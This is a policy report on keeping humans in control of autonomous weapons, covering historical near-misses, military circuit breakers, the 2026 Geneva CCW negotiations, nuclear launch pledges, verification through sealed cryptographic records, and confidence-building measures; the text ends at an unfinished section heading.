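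Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* argues that an autonomous system would have decided to fire on the information Petrov had, and that people need at least a minute to think before making such a decision. The point about time is sound, but whether an autonomous system would have fired depends on its rules. Petrov thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An engineer could have programmed a system to ignore an attack that small, or to wait until ground radars confirmed it. A person has the advantage when engineers didn't foresee the fault.

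One objection is that we remember Petrov because he was right. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time. His case therefore can't show how well people recognise a real attack, and they sometimes fail to. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft that were on their way to attack Pearl Harbor, but an officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers.

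A pause can still be worthwhile if people make mistakes in both directions, because one kind of mistake may kill more people than the other. Suppose that waiting three minutes during a real attack on the border leads to 5 more deaths on average, while firing back after a false alarm leads to 50. If people use the pause to identify all the false alarms, waiting saves lives on average as long as more than 1 alarm in 11 is false. If they identify only half of them, more than 1 in 6 must be false. The figures would be very different for a ship with a missile 20 seconds away, where waiting could kill the whole crew.

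During the Cuban missile crisis, a pause helped even though the attack was real. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow, killing the pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States would attack the missile site responsible if this happened, a counter-fire rule much like North's. Kennedy chose not to apply it that day because he suspected that the shootdown was not simply a deliberate escalation by Moscow. The crisis ended the next day. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in that crisis that the officials avoided.

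The same case also counts against relying on people alone, because officers fired the missile without permission. Human control prevented a wider war because someone with more authority, and more to lose, had time to consider the response. Several nuclear powers have since pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but no comparable pledge covers conventional weapons on a border.

### Circuit breakers for weapons

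The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of stock-market circuit breakers. It would automatically restrict AI-driven operations when fighting exceeds a set intensity, giving commanders time to assess what was happening. Armies have a selfish reason to want such a limit, since weapons operating at machine speed can also attack their own side. Sauer considers this danger an incentive for militaries to keep humans in the decision.

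Some kinds of circuit breaker would work much better than others in the border example. The table shows what happens if North adopts each limit and South's weapons don't change.

| Limit on North's automatic fire | Effect on the exchange | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No automatic reply to the loss of a drone | Ends when South shoots down the drone | South can destroy drones cheaply |
| No automatic fire across the border | Ends when South shoots down the drone | South's launchers survive if the attack is real |
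| One salvo, then a person must approve | Ends after one salvo from each side | South may fire again while North waits |
| Automatic mode expires after five minutes | None, because the rockets run out first | Operators must keep renewing it |
| Hold fire if the radio link fails | None, unless the link fails | South can silence the launchers by jamming |

Limits on area or on the number of shots work better than time limits in a fast exchange of fire because they don't depend on how quickly it grows. A five-minute limit is far too long if the exchange doubles in under half a minute. Time limits are useful for a munition that might circle for hours and encounter people its operators didn't expect.

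The table also shows that one side can break the cycle alone, since South's launchers have no fire to return if North's don't shoot. Experts in a tabletop game that CNAS ran with Stanford University's Hoover Institution similarly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused to agree to them or broke them, according to Breaking Defense. Because a circuit breaker can work when only one side uses it, it is easier to adopt than a general rule that a person must approve every strike, which can leave an army at a disadvantage throughout a war.

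An enemy who knows the limits can still exploit them. If South plans a deliberate attack and knows that North's launchers pause after one salvo, it can time its second salvo for the pause. North could keep the limit secret, but then the limit wouldn't reassure South. A better solution is to limit only North's fire at targets across the border. During a pause, North would then lose an opportunity to hit back, but its guns could still shoot down incoming rockets.

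The right response to a failure also depends on the weapon's target. In a 2018 presentation, Scharre asked whether an autonomous system would "fail-safe or fail-deadly", and listed a "runaway gun", which keeps firing when it should have stopped, among the dangers. For North's launchers, holding fire is the safe default. But a ship's gun that holds fire whenever its link fails could let a missile through, so it may be safer for the gun to keep defending the ship within a short range.

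None of these limits resolves the dispute that follows the first shots. In the example, the two commanders don't speak for 12 minutes, and a pause has to last until they do. If their headquarters had a direct line that officers tested every day, the commanders might speak within two minutes. The pause could then be much shorter, and commanders would have less reason to switch it off.

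## What have states agreed about human control of force?

North could hold back its own launchers without South's agreement, but most governments want rules that bind their rivals too. They have discussed such rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not adopted one that requires a person to approve each strike. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, which may not be legally binding. Agreement has been easier on nuclear weapons, where seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the decision to use them.

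### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the talks on autonomous weapons began after Heyns's 2013 report. At the suggestion of Brazil and France, the parties held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a group of governmental experts to work on recommendations.

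In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability can't pass to a machine. An officer who sends a munition to hunt radars over a whole district, and accepts responsibility for whatever it hits, could comply with these three. The group also left open whether the principles should lead to a treaty, a political declaration or just clearer guidance on existing law.

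Most parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules at the convention's review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing it. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 on "possible measures". In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more definite task of developing elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding its legal form.

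The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The March 2026 version described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This definition covers the radar-hunting munition but not software that only proposes targets, so a rule based on it would not affect an officer who spends six seconds approving each target on a bombing list.

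The drafts took what diplomats call a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects the user can't confine to military targets. Using such a weapon is already illegal, so this tier would mostly restate the law. The second tier would regulate other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack.

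States disagreed most about how to describe the human role. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, over 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in March. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An operator can act carefully and in good faith before launching a weapon that he can't control afterwards, so the American wording could lead to different weapons than a standard of human control would.

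Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on 5 September. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, says American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. If that is accurate, the countries reached consensus partly by dropping the provision closest to an approval requirement. They also don't seem to have settled which weapons to ban. Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, the president of the November conference, said the next two years of work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

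### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict the weapons, according to Khaama Press. They wanted to finish within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes a similar plan from a group of 50 states led by Ireland. That plan would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, to draft a protocol.

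The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years over them, as IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. The conference adopted something in between:

| | Task | Time allowed | Legally binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-state proposal | Negotiate a treaty | One year | Yes |
| American proposal | Draft guidelines | Five years | No |
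| Mandate adopted | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | Undecided |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda from the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported. The dispute was largely about the European Union, which a Russian representative accused of making "politically motivated statements". Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), says the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates spent the week in informal meetings and never reviewed the convention, as they had come to do. Some of this obstruction probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with autonomous weapons.

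Opposition to binding rules was broader. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, counts around 100 countries in favour and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, adds that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement.

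The inclusion of France and Germany is puzzling, because both had joined the Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate in October. The most likely explanation is the compromise France was promoting, which Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes as a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. A government can want negotiations to start soon but want only part of the result to be law. China also expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. It would give up very little if the protocol banned only the weapons it called unacceptable in 2022.

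The talks ended on 21 November. The experts' mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because, Thöni said, some delegations objected to "negotiate". Rauf says Russia also insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. But they work by consensus, so a state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again.

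### An achievement or a missed opportunity?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", according to A News. She said states could still make the instrument legally binding, but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted more. In October 2023, he and the president of the ICRC had urged states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, Computer Weekly reported.

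The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Docherty, of Human Rights Watch, said states can agree a treaty in 15 months. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

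The mandate is a modest advance on 2021, when the parties agreed to ten days of talks about possible measures. They now have two years and a duty to produce one instrument. But campaigners are right that the opponents have promised nothing about its content. A ban will also be harder to get if armies spend those two years buying the weapons it would prohibit, because they would then have to give them up.

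### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC has put forward the best-known plan for a treaty. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest:

- It would ban unpredictable weapons, whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that went on learning after its release would be an example.
- It would ban weapons that target people.
- Other autonomous weapons could attack only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature. There would be limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and on using them near civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

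Under this plan, a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles by itself. The drone that hunts soldiers along a line of trees would be illegal, even if it never mistook a surrendering man for a fighter. The army could keep the drone if a person selected each target, because it would then no longer be an autonomous weapon. The ban therefore comes close to requiring human approval for attacks on people, while the plan relies on limits and supervision for attacks on objects.

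The Harpy is a harder case because a military radar is an acceptable type of target, but nobody could switch the munition off in time. As with the Senate committee's provision on intervention, much would depend on whether a built-in time limit counted as a substitute for being able to switch it off. If it didn't, countries that own Harpys would have to give them up.

### The opponents' reasons

The United States gives three main reasons for opposing a fixed standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute commentary. It argues that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution. It also argues that a fixed standard could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who don't follow it, and that people remain accountable for the use of a weapon even when the weapon acts on its own.

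The first reason is partly true, but existing law doesn't specify when someone must make the judgment. A commander could make it for a whole area an hour before the attack. If governments think that is too early, they need a more specific rule.

American diplomats also repeat the Pentagon's point that no single standard suits every weapon. That is a good objection to requiring approval for each shot, but a weaker one to the Red Cross plan, which treats a gun firing at missiles differently from a drone hunting people. The plan would still rule out some uses that many soldiers would defend, such as a turret that fires automatically at fighters rushing a small outpost at night.

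Fear of less scrupulous enemies is a reason not to accept limits unilaterally. A treaty that bound Russia and China would help reduce that fear, but not if those countries stayed out of it or secretly broke it.

Russia opposes the proposed law and also objects to the vocabulary. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia told the UN in 2024 that it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "reliability" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. The terms are vague, but states would normally define them in treaty negotiations, which Russia blocked.

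### How consensus shapes the result

The CCW has 128 parties, and each can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be about 28%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the proposal would be almost certain to pass.

A state that dislikes a treaty rule can usually refuse to join, and the rule won't bind it. Under consensus, it can also stop other states from adopting the rule in that forum. It doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the law stays as it is if the talks fail. States that want a treaty must then choose between vague wording and no agreement. This helps explain why the November mandate uses the word "instrument", which can mean anything from a binding protocol to a list of good practices.

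Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That claim overlooks a binding 2003 protocol, though the protocol mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war and doesn't ban any weapon.

The consensus rule keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks. They might leave if the others could outvote them, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries unlikely to build the weapons. A text the United States, Russia and China all accepted could matter more than a stricter one that none of them joined, provided it contained some real limits.

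### Votes in New York and treaties made elsewhere

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China and Israel were among those that abstained, according to the UN record.

The full Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and created a new forum for discussing the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support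 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports.

The ICRC describes the latest resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, but the 163 governments that voted for it may not all want a binding treaty. Only around 100 states supported binding rules in Geneva a month later, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because more than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament don't bind states, so a government gives up little by voting for one.

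The Assembly could still start treaty negotiations by majority vote. Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Rauf calls this an "Oslo Process", after the talks that produced the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. He expects supporters to decide whether to try it once they see what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028. The September text would be useful in any forum. Blanchard and Goussac had already recommended in 2025 that states build on the experts' draft, whichever forum and legal form they preferred.

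### Why nuclear launch is easier

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain had promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. That August it joined France and the United States in a broader commitment to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association.

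American law contains a weaker version. The defence act for fiscal 2025 states, as policy rather than as a ban, that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

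These commitments were easier to make than a rule for conventional weapons, partly because only nine governments have nuclear weapons, while dozens can build or buy armed drones. Leaders also have little wish to give up the decision, because letting software start a nuclear war would gain them almost nothing and might destroy their country, whereas letting drones fire without approval may help an army win more duels. In the two-state game from earlier, nuclear accidents would do so much harm that each state would do best to keep human approval whatever its rival did.

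A ballistic missile also allows more time. It may take 30 minutes to arrive, whereas the ship's crew had 20 seconds. Detecting and assessing the attack takes some of that time but leaves enough for a person to say yes or no.

The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders before they can order retaliation. That fear was the Soviet Union's reason for building its "dead hand" system.

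### What the nuclear pledges leave out

The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to *use* nuclear weapons, so software could still detect an apparent attack, estimate its size, and recommend targets for a response. Britain, France and the United States chose broader wording that also covers actions that inform the decision. But an officer could count as "involved" just by passing on the software's conclusion. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and aren't discussing how to put the principle into practice.

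Even when a human makes the decision, much depends on early warning. Suppose an AI system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years on average, while the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would then be real. A president who knew this would wait for more evidence, but one who saw only the words "attack detected", and knew that the system had never missed anything in tests, might not.

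Target planning raises the problem of hurried approval again. If software prepares a list of 200 targets for a retaliatory strike, the president can't review them in ten minutes and has to rely on whatever officers checked beforehand. The Senate committee's draft doesn't restrict the use of AI to plan targets. A separate bill, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June, would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

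The broad agreement on nuclear launch has not made further agreement easy. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, although both had promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons.

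### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has tried to set standards without a treaty. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other states could endorse. The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems, so it is broader than the Geneva text.

States that endorse the declaration agree to review their weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, and test systems throughout their service. They should also train staff to recognise automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would address several of the failures in the Patriot accidents. But the declaration calls for people to use "appropriate care" and doesn't require anyone to approve a strike.

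The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the version that states began endorsing that November omitted it. A similar sentence appeared in the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors or penalties, so its influence depends heavily on whether the United States promotes and follows it. The Trump administration has shown less interest in such efforts, and in November 2025 it opposed a general UN resolution on military AI that passed 166 to 5. The declaration's measures could still guide an army that wants to follow them.

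## Could states check that a person approves each strike?

The Political Declaration has no inspectors, and it is unclear what they would inspect, since nobody can see from outside whether a drone is set to wait for approval. Missiles are much easier to check. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell some types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example and notes that AI systems have no comparable test.

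Armies would probably refuse to let foreigners read their weapons' software, because doing so would help an enemy build better decoys. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a general problem in arms control, because the information needed to monitor an agreement can also expose the weaknesses of the state being monitored. Even if a government did open its code, it could upload a different version after the inspectors left. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself.

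*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests a more limited inspection. Inspectors would look for AI chips, establish which parts of the weapon they control, and keep a digital fingerprint of the approved software to detect later changes. This might work for a ship's gun whose software changes once a year. In Ukraine, programmers may need to change a drone's software within weeks to counter new jamming, and every update would require another inspection.

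### Sealing the records

Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed a different approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). An army would keep evidence that a person ordered each attack it made, instead of proving that a weapon can't attack by itself. The evidence would stay secret unless there was an inquiry.

The scheme relies on a cryptographic *hash*, a short code computed from a file in such a way that changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. For an attack on a truck by a remotely operated drone, it would work roughly like this:

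1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key that identifies them. The console doesn't work without the keys.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders the attack, a device called a glass box computes a hash of the last stretch of the recording and stores it with the time. The device's design is public, hence the name.
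4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the drone fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The army keeps the recordings.
6. If somebody alleges that the drone attacked by itself, the organisation asks for the recording, computes its hash and compares it with the stored one.

The order must come before the shot. If the drone's box records a shot at 10:00:05 and the console's box records an order at 10:00:09, the order can't have caused the attack. A copy of the console's hash stored on the drone also shows that the drone and console were in contact.

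Sealed declarations are an older idea in arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that in 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a cryptographic scheme for declaring where NATO and Soviet forces were in Europe. Altmann expects the extra cost for drones to be negligible, because armies already record their remote attacks.

A leak of the stored codes would show how many attacks an army had made and when, because the times are stored with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. An enemy knows about most of the attacks it suffers, so the loss of secrecy may be small, but commanders would still dislike it.

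### What the records would prove

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the recording since the glass box sealed it, but not that the recording was true. An army could feed the console a fake command and a synthetic video of an operator's hands, and the glass box would seal those too. Inspectors could make this harder by checking how the boxes are installed. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically.

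Even a genuine recording might show only that someone pressed a button. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike on the school in Minab to out-of-date data, which still listed the site as a military compound. If an officer approved the strike on that basis, a sealed record would have shown human approval, and the strike would still have hit a school full of children. But it would also show what the officer saw and how long he looked at it, which is more than outsiders usually learn about a strike.

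Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much higher standard than a button press. A commander must be able to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and must hold fire if he can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a chain of records that would link a weapon's decisions to the officer who approved the plan. Those records could be complete and accurate even if nobody had approved any individual strike.

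An army could also withhold evidence. Suppose it makes 5,000 drone attacks in a year, 100 of them without approval, and inspectors ask for the records of 100 attacks chosen at random. They have about an 87% chance of picking at least one unapproved attack. But consoles burn and hard drives fail in a war, so the army could say it has lost 5% of its records and hide all 100 unapproved attacks among the 250 missing files. The inspectors would then find about five gaps in their sample and no violations. Treating every gap as a violation would punish an honest army that had lost records in combat.

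That calculation assumes the inspectors have a full list of attacks, which is doubtful for drones that explode on their targets and destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann suggests that these drones send their data to the control station just before they strike. But then the attacker holds all the evidence, and a drone whose link is jammed can't send anything. The scheme therefore works best for large drones that fire missiles and return, and worst for the cheap ones that armies are most likely to make autonomous.

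The delay is another weakness. Altmann envisages an inquiry months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help the enemy. Some wars end sooner than that. A country at peace makes no attacks, so it has no records with which to reassure its neighbours. It could require approval for every shot in peacetime and have software that fires without approval ready for the first day of a war.

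Gubrud and Altmann reply that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That is probably right for a new kind of swarm, but it is less convincing for a drone that already finds and ranks targets and only needs an operator's approval to strike. The army can openly test everything except striking without approval. It could also compare the software's choices with the operators' decisions to learn how well the drone would do alone.

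*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special AI chips might one day let a drone prove how it makes decisions. A government could stop taking part at any moment, but the report argues that the arrangement could still be stable if each side wanted to verify the other and could respond in kind. The idea is speculative and would require armies to use these chips. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, reportedly ran on a small computer made for civilian robots.

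### Clues from the battlefield

An opponent can look for evidence without relying on the attacker's records. Altmann lists two signs that weapons may be attacking without approval: they react faster than a person could, or a swarm splits into more independent groups than the attacker could plausibly have operators for. An army could program its drones to pause for a few seconds, as if a person were approving each strike, but it would lose much of the speed it gained by skipping approval. It would still keep other advantages, such as needing fewer operators.

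Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also recommends examining wrecks. He considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone has no means of receiving commands, and thinks a drone with no specialised AI chip probably lacked autonomous capabilities. Both tests have exceptions. A fire-and-forget missile may receive no commands after launch either, and the Harpy could recognise radar signals long before such chips existed. Kallenborn warns that a large number of drones can fly pre-programmed routes without choosing targets, and that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

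These clues are unlikely to prove a violation on their own, but they could justify asking for the sealed records. An army that refused to produce them would look more suspicious than one that had never promised to keep such records.

How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a seismologist. Seismic readings could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspections could be used as cover for spying. The two sides settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

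### Limits that are easier to see

A similar compromise for autonomous weapons would leave the approval setting alone and limit something that outsiders can observe.

| Limit | What outsiders could observe | What they would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Who died, and perhaps the type of warhead | Whether a person approved the attack |
| Small area and short duration | Battery or fuel capacity, and where wrecks land | Limits set only in software |
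| Minimum size | Weight and explosive charge | Whether large weapons need approval |
| Maximum number | Ships and large launch vehicles | Small drones in garages |
| No deployment near a border | Launchers, by satellite or observers | Drones hidden in ordinary trucks |

The Red Cross considers the limit on targeting people the most important, but it is among the hardest to check because a piloted drone can leave the same wreckage as an autonomous one. A government could ban small fragmentation warheads on autonomous drones, but a soldier may be able to swap warheads in minutes.

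Limits on area and duration are easier to check if they are physical. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and has 20 minutes of power can't travel more than about 33 kilometres, whatever software it runs. If its wreck turns up outside an agreed zone, the army has broken the limit whether or not somebody approved the strike. But a short range also makes the drone less useful for other purposes, including attacks that a person approves.

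The size limit has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams because exploding musket balls caused terrible wounds. According to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed a similar minimum for these weapons at a 2019 meeting. It would prohibit swarms of tiny drones that kill people one by one, but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The article, by an AI researcher who favours a complete ban, objects that such a treaty would accept the principle that machines may choose whom to kill. He also expects manufacturers to push against the limit and a black market to emerge.

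Counting small drones is hopeless, since Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million. Restricting where larger weapons are placed is more promising. Suppose North's and South's rocket launchers have a range of 40 kilometres and each country keeps them 30 kilometres from the border. The launchers are then at least 60 kilometres apart and can't reach each other, so the exchange in the border example would not start, whatever the software settings. Satellites could monitor where the launchers are. But the rockets would also give less help to soldiers defending the border against an invasion.

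### Blinding lasers and landmines

Many arms control agreements operate without inspectors. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, is the usual example of an arms ban that succeeded without inspections. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese company was marketing such a laser, and the United States was developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judge that the ban has worked remarkably well.

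The ban on blinding lasers succeeded even though violations are not easy to detect before use. Armies still have lasers that measure distance or dazzle people temporarily, and some of these can also damage an eye. But armies lost little by giving up deliberate blinding, since they had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. A campaign of blinding would also leave hundreds of victims with recognisable injuries.

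The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has a clearer rule and better monitoring. It bans mines that explode when a person steps on them, members report on the destruction of their stocks, and campaigners publish their own findings. Yet Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They believed that mines would help them stop an invasion by a country that openly used them, so better inspections to catch secret cheating wouldn't have kept them in the treaty.

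Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most in whether states want arms control. They also think armies at war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. The landmine withdrawals fit both claims. Mines gained military value when Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia did not match the restraint that the treaty required of its members.

Breaches of a rule that a person must approve each strike are harder to detect than breaches of either ban. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that autonomous weapons differ in kind from the weapons states have banned without inspections, and that proposed checks would be extremely difficult and costly to enforce. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every use of autonomous weapons. But requiring approval puts an army at far less of a disadvantage in a planned bombing than in missile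 defence, and the landmine case suggests that a narrow rule for planned attacks would last longer than a broad one, even if inspectors could check neither.

Weaker rules can also survive after countries leave a ban. All five countries that left the landmine treaty still belong to a 1996 CCW protocol that limits the area and duration of mine use. It requires armies to fence and mark the areas where they lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines, and to use self-destructing ones elsewhere. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) uses landmine rules as a model for regulating autonomous weapons without banning them. However, Russia has mined Ukraine heavily despite belonging to the protocol.

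The landmine treaty also requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and an army then needs time to make and lay mines. A state that left an agreement on human approval might need only an afternoon to update its drones to strike without approval.

### Rules for encounters, hotlines and notice

Rivals can try to prevent accidents without knowing whether each other's weapons need human approval. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) recommends *confidence-building measures*, which are steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and avoid unwanted war. They usually involve sharing information, giving notice or allowing some monitoring.

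One model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of near misses between their ships and aircraft. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing vessels. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain could see whether the other ship was obeying.

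Similar rules for drones could set a minimum distance from foreign ships, require a drone to broadcast that nobody is on board, and specify a warning before anyone shoots at it. They would address accidents such as the stray patrol drone in the border example. They would also have to be more precise than the old rules. CNAS observes that a machine can't interpret an order as broad as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a human captain can follow.

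CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examines such measures for the Indo-Pacific, where Chinese and American forces often meet. Agreement there may be difficult because a rule about who must keep away from whom can look like a concession about who owns the water. There has also been little work on the details. Founders Pledge, a charity that gave CNAS $100,000 to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", reports that one participant at a workshop on the subject believed people had spent more hours on the question that day than on all previous days combined.

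A hotline would let North's and South's commanders talk soon after the first shots. It needs no verification, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between local headquarters might be more dependable, because answering it would be routine rather than a political gesture.

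Governments can announce military exercises in advance so that other countries are less likely to fear an attack. In 1975 European and North American governments agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A troop threshold would miss an automated force, because 50 people might launch 2,000 drones, so governments would have to count launchers or drones instead. An announced exercise can also be a cover for preparing a real attack, as when Russia held exercises in Belarus shortly before invading Ukraine in 2022. An exercise is more reassuring if foreign observers can attend and the troops go home on the announced day.

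### Acting alone

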